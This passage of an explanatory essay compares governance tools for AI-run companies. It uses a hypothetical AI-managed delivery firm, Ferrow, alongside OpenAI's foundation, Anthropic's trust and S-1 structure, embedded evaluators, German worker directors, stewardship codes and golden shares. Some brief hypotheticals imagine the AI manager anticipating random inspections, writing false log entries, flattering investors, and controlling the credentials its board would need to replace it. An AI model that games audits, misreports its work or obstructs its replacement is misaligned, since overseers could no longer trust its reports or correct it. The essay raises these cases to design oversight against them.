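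Random checks can shorten it, and they don't have to be large. If 1% of the vans have dangerous brakes, an outside mechanic who examines 300 vans chosen at random will find at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A mechanic has to inspect about the same number of vans whether the company has 5,000 or 50,000, so a part-time board can check a very big company cheaply. The check fails if the AI manager learns in advance which vans the mechanic will pick.

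Once the directors find a fault, they will probably start by changing the AI manager's instructions. Their last resort is to replace it, which they may not be able to afford. Suppose Ferrow loses $2 million for every day that parcels don't move. If a substitute takes ten days to get running, replacing the AI manager costs $20 million, and directors who think only of shareholders will tolerate any fault that costs less. If Ferrow keeps a second system ready and practices the switch every few months, the cost might drop to $1 million. The directors should also control the accounts and passwords needed for the switch, because otherwise they would need the AI manager's help to replace it.

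A board has a better chance of steering an AI manager than shareholders or customers do if it has four votes, an independent source of information and a tested substitute for that manager. It may still choose to save $40 million on brakes, because the shareholders who elect it may want the money. Two leading AI developers have tried to change this by letting someone other than ordinary shareholders choose the board.

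### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

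Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured in October 2025 before agreeing not to object:

- The foundation has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The PBC has the same mission as the foundation.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
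- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the PBC's. He may attend all PBC board meetings and receives whatever information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair, must not sit on the PBC's board.
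- The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The safety duty is unusually strict. If Ferrow's directors had the same duty and brakes counted as a safety matter, they could not consider the $40 million saving. Directors with an ordinary PBC's duty could weigh it against the $100 million of harm, and a court would probably accept either decision.

The separation between the boards is much weaker. Only two of the foundation's directors had to be off the PBC's board by the one-year deadline, which passed on October 28, 2026. The others may sit on both boards, and so may end up supervising their own decisions.

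OpenAI has sold many new shares since the restructuring. This reduces earlier owners' stakes, but the commitments don't make the foundation's appointment rights depend on a minimum stake. The rights could still change in other ways, and the attorney general's right to receive notice doesn't let her refuse a change. However, she can go to court on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. This power matters because the foundation has no shareholders who could vote out its directors.

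### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is also a PBC, but its founders thought the legal form was too weak. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law lets a PBC's directors consider the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce the public purpose, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

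Anthropic therefore split control between a trust and its founders, as its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out. It filed the form in October, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) add details.

| Who | Kind of share | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
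| The seven founders, through a company they own | One Class F share | 50.1% of most other votes, including elections for the other three directors |
| Public shareholders, and founders with their ordinary shares | Class A | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders | Class E | A few limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N | None, except where the law requires it |

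The trust has five trustee seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The four in office are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

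*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Their influence comes mainly from the directors they pick, so they are in a similar position to Ferrow's shareholders, except that there are only five trustees and they can win the vote. According to Zinner, one of their four seats needs an additional approval.

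A right to elect a majority of the board gives less control if a seat stays empty. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), reports that the trust had still not replaced him in early October. That left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

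The founders' share carries no right to profits, and new shares can't dilute it. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of these ordinary shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them. They would then bear very little of the cost of a safety measure or an expensive mistake.

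### How these powers can end

The founders lose their special share once the number of them in its holding company has stayed below three for 90 days. Until then, if no majority of them agrees on how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will become staggered after the founders' share ends, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. The trust would still elect a majority, because its share has no expiry date. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share ending up with someone who isn't bound by the mission, in which case the directors would still have to follow the charter's public-purpose provisions.

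The trust's power has no expiry date, but it can be amended. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, says that a supermajority of shareholders can act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority rises over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes Anthropic's confirmation that the shareholders don't need the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

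Some check on the trustees is reasonable, since they choose their own successors and could make terrible decisions. But the trust is supposed to supervise a company led by its founders. If the founders and employees agree to take a risk and the trust's directors object, the trust may be unable to stop them.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Trustees and foundation directors who meet management a few times a year have the same problem as Ferrow's board: they get most of their information from the people or systems they supervise. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of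 embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope.

The evaluators may publish their findings, within limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These limits can hide a lot from the public. When METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors go faster. In an earlier review, examples withheld from the public version had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

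Directors have less reason to accept redactions, because they are allowed to see the company's secrets. They should ask for the full report and meet the evaluators without management in the room. This gives the board an independent source of information, which Blue Bell's directors lacked. Unlike a bank examiner, however, METR has no state power behind it and can only report what it finds. Its reports can help people notice problems and get that information to the board, but the board still needs its own motive to act.

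### What German worker directors changed

Evaluators can tell a board about a problem but can't vote on it. Germany gives employees voting seats on company boards, and its experience is the best evidence on what happens when people other than shareholders get seats.

Large German companies have a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and watches the managers. Employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. Even with half the seats, the employees' representatives can lose a vote, because the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who can break ties.

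*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a change in the law to study the one-third rule. Stock corporations founded before August 10, 1994 generally had to have worker directors even if they were small, and they had to keep those seats after the law changed. Those founded later were exempt if they had fewer than 500 employees. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades.

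Jäger and his coauthors compared the older stock corporations with the newer ones. They then subtracted the difference between older and newer limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. This removes the effects of anything that made all companies founded in 1993 different from those founded in 1995.

The study found no increase in what companies with worker directors paid comparable workers. These companies also had more capital, such as buildings and machinery, both in total and per worker. Both findings differ from a common prediction that worker directors would push up wages and that owners would respond by investing less. Companies with worker directors also outsourced less work, and the study found no clear effect on profits.

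This is encouraging for anyone who wants users or the public on the board of an AI company, since it suggests that giving them a third of the seats needn't deter investment. But workers presumably wanted higher pay, and a third of the seats didn't get it for them. Users with a third of Ferrow's board might not get lower prices either, and directors representing the public might lose every vote on brakes.

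Workers also have advantages that users lack. They know the business from the inside, they see one another every day and many belong to a union. Ferrow's 10 million customers would have as little reason to study the candidates as its million shareholders do. Nobody could list the pedestrians who might get hit, so a city government or a road safety group would have to choose a director for them.

A mechanic might be the most useful director Ferrow could add, because she would know about the brakes on the first night. But the German thresholds for worker board seats depend on the number of employees, and as AI managers replace staff, a company could become very large without ever having more than 500.

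### Whether money wins anyway

Even a board with the right mission and good information may give in to pressure for profit. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift". In their account, a public company gradually gives up its social goals because its directors fear a takeover or think the law requires them to maximize profit.

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from ordinary shareholders but left them exposed to employees and suppliers, whom they paid partly in shares. It calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as any shareholder and can also cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, which gave its employees a lot to lose, and in November 2023 its board had to reinstate Sam Altman days after dismissing him. The chapter acknowledges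 that it can only speculate about the causes of that reversal.

Anthropic's suppliers have similar leverage today. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after its sale of shares and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner. Their Class N shares carry almost no votes, but suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

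The best reply is that some companies have resisted this pressure for a very long time. Foundations control several big European firms, including the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The chapter itself cites research that such firms do relatively well financially and that the structure can protect a mission or limit short-term profit seeking. The structure works better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers, which is a good reason to put more than two separate directors on the board of OpenAI's foundation. It also works better when the directors think of themselves as owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to do so on one-year terms, although trustees who keep renewing their terms might.

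The comparison with a brewer is limited, because a brewer doesn't have to keep buying computing power on the scale of an AI developer. But money can also give a board more freedom. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its sale of shares, and Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The new money alone would cover about 20 months of payments at that rate, so the directors could delay a dangerous product for a while without running out of cash. They could not delay it indefinitely, because the company's commitments total roughly $900 billion over a longer period.

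An AI manager would change who can put pressure on a board, because it owns no shares and can't lead a staff walkout or take a job at a rival. If Ferrow had a mission-bound board and few employees, the directors would have much less to fear from inside the company than OpenAI's did. The supplier of the AI model would have more power over them, because it could stop every van by ending one contract. Before quarreling with that supplier, the directors should make sure that Ferrow can run on another supplier's model.

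## Stewardship codes

A stewardship code is a set of principles, usually voluntary, on how institutional investors should monitor, engage with and vote at the companies whose shares they own. Institutional investors are organizations, such as pension funds, insurers and asset managers, that mostly invest other people's money. Engaging with a company means trying to improve its strategy, conduct or handling of risk by discussing them with its directors or managers, usually in private. A fund that owns 8% of Ferrow may have no seat on the board, but the directors will usually talk to it because they need its votes.

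### What the British code asks of investors

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator of company reporting and audit, published *The UK Stewardship Code* (2010) after the financial crisis. It asked institutional investors to:

- publish a policy on stewardship
- manage their conflicts of interest
- monitor the companies they own
- decide when and how to put more pressure on a company
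- be willing to act with other investors
- have a clear voting policy and disclose their votes
- report on what they have done.

Investors could depart from any principle if they explained why. If private talks fail, the code suggests stronger steps, which it calls escalation. A fund worried about Ferrow's brakes would start with a confidential meeting. It could then complain through Ferrow's advisers, meet the chairman, act jointly with other funds, criticize the company in public and propose a resolution. Finally, it could call a special shareholders' meeting to change the board. Under the code, the fund would also remain free to sell its shares.

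*The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, has six principles for investors. They cover combining stewardship with investment decisions, responding to market-wide risks, engaging, using votes and other rights, overseeing outside fund managers, and monitoring advisers. Escalation no longer has its own principle. In its *Feedback statement* (2025), the FRC explains that escalation and working with other investors are tools, not ends in themselves. Some respondents feared the change would make both look less important.

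To become or remain a signatory, an investor must send the FRC a report every year on what it did and what resulted. Every four years it also describes its policies, staff and conflicts of interest. If the FRC accepts the report, the investor appears on the public list of signatories and must put the report on its website.

The FRC accepted only 125 of the 189 applicants in the first round under the previous version of the code, according to IR Impact's *FRC publishes signatories to new UK Stewardship Code* (2021). But it promised not to remove any existing signatory in 2026, so that investors could get used to the new format. Dechert's *New UK Stewardship Code 2026 Published By The Financial Reporting Council* (2025) expects normal assessments of existing signatories to resume in 2027.

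Being on the list matters to fund managers because clients may check it. But the FRC judges only the investors' reports. It can't make a fund phone Ferrow, and the code gives it no power over Ferrow.

### How the definition of stewardship changed

The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* (2012) described stewardship as aiming to promote the long-term success of companies so that the people who provide the money also prosper. The more ambitious 2020 version defined stewardship as managing money to create long-term value for clients, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society" (quoted in LCP's *UK Stewardship Code*, 2019).

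The 2026 definition includes only long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries. According to the text below it, investors also take into account the economy, the environment and society, because their beneficiaries depend on all three. The FRC changed the definition because some people had read the old wording as requiring every signatory to deliver those wider benefits as separate goals.

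ShareSoc, a group that represents individual shareholders, welcomes the change in *2026 FRC Stewardship Code*. It reports that companies had faced questions on issues they thought didn't matter to their business, seemingly so that fund managers could fill in their annual reports. Grogan-Fenn (2025) reports in *Definition Downgrade* that others criticized the FRC for removing the environment and society from the definition.

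The new wording is probably worse for Ferrow's pedestrians, because a fund that wants the brake inspections back now has to show more clearly that its clients would benefit. It might still do this by citing the principle on market-wide risks, since a fund that owns part of every company also owns part of those that Ferrow harms.

Suppose the fund owns 8% of every listed company, and $50 million of the yearly harm falls on other listed companies, such as health insurers and the victims' employers. The fund's clients get $3.2 million of Ferrow's $40 million saving but lose $4 million through their shares in the other companies, so they would be $800,000 better off with the inspections. If less than $40 million of the harm fell on other listed companies, the clients would be better off without the inspections.

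### Statements or results?

Sir John Kingman's 2018 *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (FRC), written for the British government, found that the FRC's assessments mostly checked what investors wrote about stewardship instead of what they achieved. When the FRC began sorting signatories into tiers in 2016, only 40 were in the top one. By the time of the review, 200 of the 278 signatories were, because more of them had expanded their policy statements. Kingman wrote that the government should seriously consider abolishing the code if it continued to produce only boilerplate.

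In the 2020 version of the UK Stewardship Code, the FRC responded by asking investors to report activities and outcomes. In the 2026 version, it also asks them to admit setbacks and tries to cut out box-ticking. About 70% of signatories have shortened their reports, by an average of 20%, according to the FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026).

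These changes answer only part of the criticism. Shorter reports are easier to read, but they don't show that investors engaged better with companies. Investors also still describe their own successes. A fund could take credit for new brake inspections at Ferrow that the board had already decided on, and the FRC would have trouble detecting this from the report. The FRC could learn more by phoning a few of the companies named in each report and asking why they had changed their practices.

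### Who pays for engagement

The FRC acknowledged in its January 2010 consultation that the system depends on enough investors being willing to spend money on engagement. Most fund managers have little financial reason to do so.

Suppose it costs $100,000 to investigate Ferrow's loss-making deliveries and hold meetings about them. The campaign has an 18% chance of success, and success would add $50 million to Ferrow's value. The expected gain is $9 million, so the campaign is worthwhile for the shareholders as a whole.

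| | Share of Ferrow | Expected gain for its clients, before fees | Expected gain for the manager | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund manager that engages | 8% | $720,000 | $360 a year | $100,000 |
| Rival index fund manager that does nothing | 8% | $720,000 | $360 a year | $0 |
| Hedge fund manager that engages | 5% | $450,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |

The index fund managers charge 0.05% of assets a year, as in the earlier voting example, and the hedge fund manager takes a fifth of its clients' profits. The rival saves the $100,000, so it can charge lower fees. The hedge fund comes much closer to breaking even. It could make the campaign profitable by buying more shares before starting it.

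Investors can share the cost. E4S's *Active Ownership* (2022) points out that working together avoids duplicated research and lets one investor lead the discussions for the rest. But if five index fund managers like the first split the cost, each would still pay $20,000 for an expected $360 a year.

A stewardship code may give managers a better reason to engage. If a pension fund gives a manager $1 billion because it considers the manager a good steward, a 0.05% fee brings in $500,000 a year, enough to pay for five campaigns. But the manager earns this money by convincing clients that it is a good steward, and a well-written report may do that more cheaply than a campaign. This could explain why so many signatories improved their policy statements once the FRC started grading them.

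If an AI agent could study Ferrow and argue with its directors for less than $360, engagement would be profitable even for the index fund manager. But Ferrow's AI manager could answer thousands of such agents without any human director reading their messages.

### What private engagement has achieved

In *Active ownership*, Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2015) studied the private records of a large investor that engaged with American companies on environmental, social and governance issues. A later summary, also called *Active Ownership* (2018), gives the sample as 2,152 series of engagements with 613 companies between 1999 and 2009. Only 18% of the series succeeded, typically after two or three engagements and a year and a half.

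That is slow for an urgent problem. At Ferrow, 18 months without brake inspections would do $150 million of harm.

*Active Ownership Academic Study* (Yeoh, 2017) quotes the paper's conclusion that companies' shares returned 2.3% more in the year after the first contact than the shares of companies of similar size. The figure was 1.8% in a 2012 draft. The gains followed successful engagements, while unsuccessful ones had no measurable effect on the share price. Ferrow is worth $5 billion, so 2.3% would be $115 million, far more than any campaign costs.

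It is hard to know how much of this the investor caused. Engagements succeeded more often at companies that worried about their reputation and were better able to make changes. Even without any meetings, those companies might have changed and their shares might have done well. If 10% of the companies would have made the same changes anyway, engagement caused fewer than half of the successes.

The study also can't show whether stewardship codes work, because it ends in 2009, before the UK had one. A good test would compare how investors' voting changed after they signed a code with how voting changed among similar investors who never signed. Even then, an investor might sign because it had already decided to engage more.

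### Japan and the United States

Japan's Financial Services Agency introduced a stewardship code in 2014 as part of the government's plans for economic growth. Like the early British codes, it lets investors depart from a principle if they explain why. The agency publishes a list of the investors who accept the code, whereas the FRC assesses applicants' reports before it lists them. A 2025 revision asks investors to tell a company how many of its shares they hold if the company asks. This is useful because companies often can't see who owns shares held through banks and brokers.

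The United States has no government stewardship code, though a group of large investors published its own principles in 2017. Federal law can discourage investors from pressing a company too hard. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* explains that anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must normally file a long disclosure form, Schedule 13D. An investor can file the shorter Schedule 13G only if it is passive, meaning it isn't trying to change or influence who controls the company.

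The SEC staff's earlier guidance on this rule generally let investors discuss executive pay or environmental policies and still use the short form (Ropes & Gray, 2025). The staff tightened that guidance in February 2025 and clarified in September 2026 what investors may still do. The table applies the current guidance to a fund that owns 6% of Ferrow.

| What the fund does | Can it still use the short form? |
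|---|---|
| Asks Ferrow to clarify its published brake policy | Yes |
| Explains its views on brakes and how they may affect its votes | Generally yes |
| Accepts Ferrow's invitation to discuss a past vote | Generally yes |
| Threatens to vote against directors unless the inspections return | Possibly not |
| Calls for the sale of Ferrow or for directors the company didn't nominate | No |

The fund may still vote against the directors, but it can't safely warn them that it will do so unless they bring back the inspections. This is a strange result, because a warning gives the board a chance to fix the problem before a director loses a seat. Under the UK code of 2010, by contrast, it was good practice for investors to tell a company in advance that they would vote against it and why.

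Freedman, Mantel and Astore write in *SEC Issues New Guidance Clarifying Ability of Schedule 13G Filers to Engage* that the 2025 guidance broadly chilled engagement. The worst of this may have been temporary. Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs Aim to Clarify the Impact* (2026) reports that investors pulled back at first but then adapted, for example by sending agendas in advance and opening meetings with disclaimers about their purpose.

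### What investors ask about AI

Large investors mostly ask companies how they govern AI. Since 2023 Norway's state investment fund has asked boards to take responsibility for their companies' use of AI, be open about it and manage the risks. Under a policy added for 2025, the proxy adviser Glass Lewis may recommend votes against directors whose poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. The policy wouldn't help Ferrow's pedestrians unless the collisions also cost shareholders money.

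Microsoft offers a rare example of changed conduct. In August 2025 the *Guardian* revealed that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The next month, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. Some shareholders had already asked the company to report on how it checks what customers do with its technology, and this pressure may have contributed to the decision. But employees had also protested, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expressed appreciation for the *Guardian*'s reporting.

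### What to ask an AI-run firm

A fund that asks Ferrow whether its AI manager is safe will get a reassuring answer, so it should ask for evidence that someone other than Ferrow can check.

| Request | What a useful answer contains | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every change to a safety rule in the past year | Compare the log with mechanics' invoices and insurance claims |
| Shutdown tests | How many parcels people delivered with the AI manager switched off | Have an outsider choose the day and watch |
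| Limits on authority | Everything the AI manager can't do without a person's approval | Have an auditor see whether Ferrow's systems block a forbidden payment |

Logs are the easiest to fake if the AI manager keeps them. Ferrow could send each entry to an outside company as soon as the AI manager writes it, so nobody can quietly rewrite it later. This wouldn't stop the AI manager from writing a false entry, which is why the invoices matter.

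Ferrow might refuse a full shutdown test, since a day without deliveries costs it $2 million. Testing one of its 50 depots would put only about $40,000 at risk. But a single-depot test might make Ferrow look better prepared than it is, because the depot could borrow experienced staff from the other 49.

A fund can check very little of this unless the board agrees, and it may not want to see everything. If the logs showed that nobody had inspected a brake for six months, the fund would have inside information and might be unable to trade Ferrow's shares lawfully until the news became public. The British codes of 2010 and 2012 recognized that investors may not want inside information. An outside auditor could solve the problem by checking the logs and publishing the results for everyone at once.

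The investors should also insist on meeting a human director. An AI manager could meet every shareholder every day and tell each of them what they wanted to hear. It might also be too easy to persuade. If it treated investors' requests as instructions, one fund could change Ferrow's maintenance policy in a single meeting, and another could reverse the change in the next.

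## Golden shares and other special vetoes

A fund can ask Ferrow to inspect its brakes and a director can vote for the inspection, but both lose if enough others disagree. A golden share carries special powers, such as a veto, however little it is worth. The holder is often a state. A government could own one golden share out of Ferrow's 100 million shares, worth $50, and still stop the company from moving abroad.

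Keystone Law's *Do golden shares really protect control?* (2026) also lists founders among the possible holders. Anthropic's founder share, which carries just over half the votes on most matters, is similar. Golden shares vary in their powers.

| Power | What the holder could do at Ferrow |
|---|---|
| Veto over a sale | Turn away a bidder who plans to drop the inspections |
| Veto over relocation | Keep the head office in the country |
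| Veto over closure | Keep a depot open |
| Veto over a change of purpose | Stop the board from rewriting the company's stated aims |
| Appointment of a director | Put someone in the boardroom |
| Access to information | Read the mechanics' records |

A veto works however scattered the other owners are, because the holder doesn't need their votes. The veto over Ferrow would be just as strong if all million shareholders ignored their voting papers, or if the company issued another 100 million shares. Only the holder has to pay attention, and a government has a reason to do so on behalf of pedestrians who own no shares.

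However, a veto can only preserve what a company already does. The holder can forbid Ferrow to stop inspecting its brakes, but can't make it start. In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), a European Court of Justice case about Belgian gas pipelines, the European Commission similarly argued that a right to object can't guarantee that a country has enough gas, whereas licences or long-term supply contracts might. Governments have found some ways around this limit, mostly by giving their consent in return for promises.

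### Britain's golden shares

British governments issued 51 golden shares as they privatized state companies and still held 20 in November 1998, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. The 20 included shares in Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and the National Grid.

The golden share in the carmaker Jaguar protected a rule that nobody could own more than 15% of the company. According to Hansard (1986), the share was meant to keep unwelcome bidders away during Jaguar's first years of independence, and it was due to lapse at the end of 1990. In October 1989 the industry minister, Nicholas Ridley, offered to give it up early if 75% of shareholders' votes supported this. He told Parliament that speculation about how he might use the share was making Jaguar's future uncertain (Hansard, 1989).

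The opposition asked Ridley why he hadn't traded the golden share in Jaguar for guarantees about jobs and factories. He answered that the share had never covered the location of plants, research or new models, and that it would soon expire anyway. A bidder could have waited 14 months without promising anything. Within days, Ford agreed to buy Jaguar.

With the oil company Britoil, the government did make a trade. When Nigel Lawson was energy minister, he had called its golden share "the most formidable deterrent" to an unacceptable takeover. BP bought most of Britoil's ordinary shares anyway. In February 1988 Lawson, by then in charge of the Treasury, told Parliament that he would not use the golden share as long as BP kept certain promises (Hansard, 1988). BP would:

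- seek to raise the recoverable reserves of Britoil's North Sea fields by at least 5%
- spend £300 million to £325 million a year on exploration by 1990
- run its British, Norwegian and Irish oil fields from Glasgow
- keep total employment in Aberdeen and Glasgow from falling because of the takeover.

Lawson said that if BP broke its promises, the government could use the share to replace Britoil's whole board. The government had used its veto to obtain promises of new activity, which the veto gave it no power to order directly.

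Two years later the government gave up the share. The energy minister Peter Morrison reported that reserves had risen 24.5% and that Scotland had gained about 500 jobs on balance (Hansard, 1990). Frank Dobson, for the opposition, pointed out that a parliamentary committee had wanted the government to keep the share for the time being and wasn't convinced that BP had acted in the spirit of its promises on jobs. He also objected that BP was counting wells in areas it had sold. Morrison replied that he had an assurance those wells would go ahead.

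BP seems to have done much of what it promised, but its promises on exploration ran only to 1990. The government had given up a power with no fixed end in return for about two years of compliance, and after that BP could operate like any other oil company.

Britain still creates golden shares. In December 2024 the government cleared the Czech-owned EP Group's takeover of Royal Mail's parent company, after EP Group promised it a share that lets ministers veto moving Royal Mail's headquarters or tax residency abroad. According to the government's summary of the deal, the veto also covers central operations. A minister told Parliament that the share would last in perpetuity, even if Royal Mail changed hands again, and would not change the government's role in running the business (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Ministers therefore can't use it to make deliveries more punctual.

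### Which designs survived in court

In 1995 a British minister said it was impossible to define in advance when the government would use its special shares (Hansard, 1995). European judges came to see such vagueness as the main problem.

EU law prohibits restrictions on moving capital between member states unless they serve an important public interest and go no further than necessary. On June 4, 2002, the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies but ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine (*Commission v France*, 2002). The court accepted that both governments had a legitimate aim in protecting energy supplies in a crisis.

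| | Belgian gas companies | Elf-Aquitaine |
|---|---|---|
| What the state could block | Transfers or changes of use of pipelines and other strategic assets, and board decisions that conflicted with energy policy | Holdings above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company, and transfers of its controlling stakes in four subsidiaries |
| How it worked | The company could act unless the minister objected in time | An investor needed approval before crossing a threshold |
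| Grounds | A threat to energy policy | "The national interest" |
| Safeguards | Strict deadlines, written reasons and court review | No criteria that told investors when to expect a refusal |
| Result | Upheld | Unlawful |

The Belgian minister had 21 days to oppose a transfer. Two government representatives could also attend board meetings without a vote and had four working days to challenge a decision. A challenge suspended the decision, but it stood if the minister did not annul it within the next eight working days.

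The Commission had suggested precise rules for gas companies instead. The court thought such rules would restrict the companies more than a veto limited to specific situations, and doubted that planning or licences alone would allow a quick enough response in a crisis. Belgium had never used its powers when the dispute began, so the court approved them based on their design, which had not been tested in an emergency.

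Britain lost the following year, in *Commission v Spain and Commission v United Kingdom* (2003). Its share in the airport company BAA came with a 15% limit on voting shares and a veto over selling an airport. The British government argued that these were ordinary company rules that didn't restrict the movement of capital, and chose not to argue that they served the public. Spain lost partly because its officials had too much discretion, even though its rules had a ten-year time limit. The judges also refused to treat a tobacco company and a commercial bank as providers of public services.

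### The U.S. Steel share, clause by clause

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025, the American government received one share of a new class, Class G. According to S&P Global (2025), the share carries the right to appoint a director and comes with a national security agreement between the companies and the government. The table lists what U.S. Steel may not do without consent. It draws on S&P Global, a Newsio article, *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), and a list posted by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and reported by Fortune (2025).

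| Act that needs consent | Details |
|---|---|
| Amend the company's charter | The security agreement allows some exceptions |
| Change the name or leave Pittsburgh | The company must also keep its legal home in the United States |
| Close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois | Until June 18, 2027, except for temporary idling or an act of God |
| Close, idle or sell any other plant | Until June 18, 2035, with the same exceptions |
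| Move production or jobs abroad | On Lutnick's list |
| Cut base salaries | Through 2030 |
| Reduce or delay investment | Covers $10.8 billion, due by 2028 |
| Buy an American competitor | Also covers competitors of U.S. Steel's suppliers |
| Change where it gets steel and raw materials | Covers material changes, with exceptions such as inadequate supplies |

The investment clause works around the fact that a veto can only block decisions. A government can't use a veto to order a company to build a steel mill, but it can get the company to promise to build one and then veto any change to that promise.

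Any act without the required consent is void from the start, according to the charter text quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*. Donald Trump or his designee must give that consent while Trump is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments must give it at any other time. The White House told reporters that the power belongs to "whoever the president is", but Spotlight PA (2025) notes that the provision names Trump. David McCall, president of the steelworkers' union, called it "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

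Lawyers who handle foreign takeovers were less surprised. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global that many of the terms resemble conditions the government often attaches to such deals. Stephen Heifetz called the president's direct involvement unique, but said one could argue it doesn't matter because the agencies report to him anyway.

The share had an effect within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at Granite City that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Lutnick phoned the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said Trump would use the share. The company reversed its decision within days, according to Fortune (2025). The White House confirmed to Transport Topics (2025) that the threat of using the share had blocked the plan.

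So the veto worked without anyone formally using it, and much faster than a lawsuit would have. The plant's supporters celebrated, but it is harder to say whether the country gained, because nobody had to publish reasons or show that national security required steel slabs to keep going to southern Illinois.

Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (November 2025) put William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, in charge of the vetoes and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. The companies had announced that the government would choose an "independent" director. Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon Steel, but he isn't independent of Kimmitt, since both work for the Commerce Department.

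### China's special management shares

China's golden shares grew out of a policy that Xi Jinping set out in 2013. A state fund would take a small stake in a large media company, which could then raise private and foreign money without the government losing all its influence (Sayari, 2026). In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to an NZ Herald report.

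The best-documented case is the social network Weibo. In April 2020 a state investor bought 1% of one of its main units and gained the right to appoint one of the unit's three directors (Yang and Goh, 2021). The investor belongs to a fund set up by China's internet regulator and its finance ministry. According to Weibo's American filings, quoted in ETCentric's *China Boosts Control by Buying Stakes in ByteDance, Weibo*, the investor can also veto certain content decisions and future financing. The veto lets it block these even if the other two directors outvote the one it appointed.

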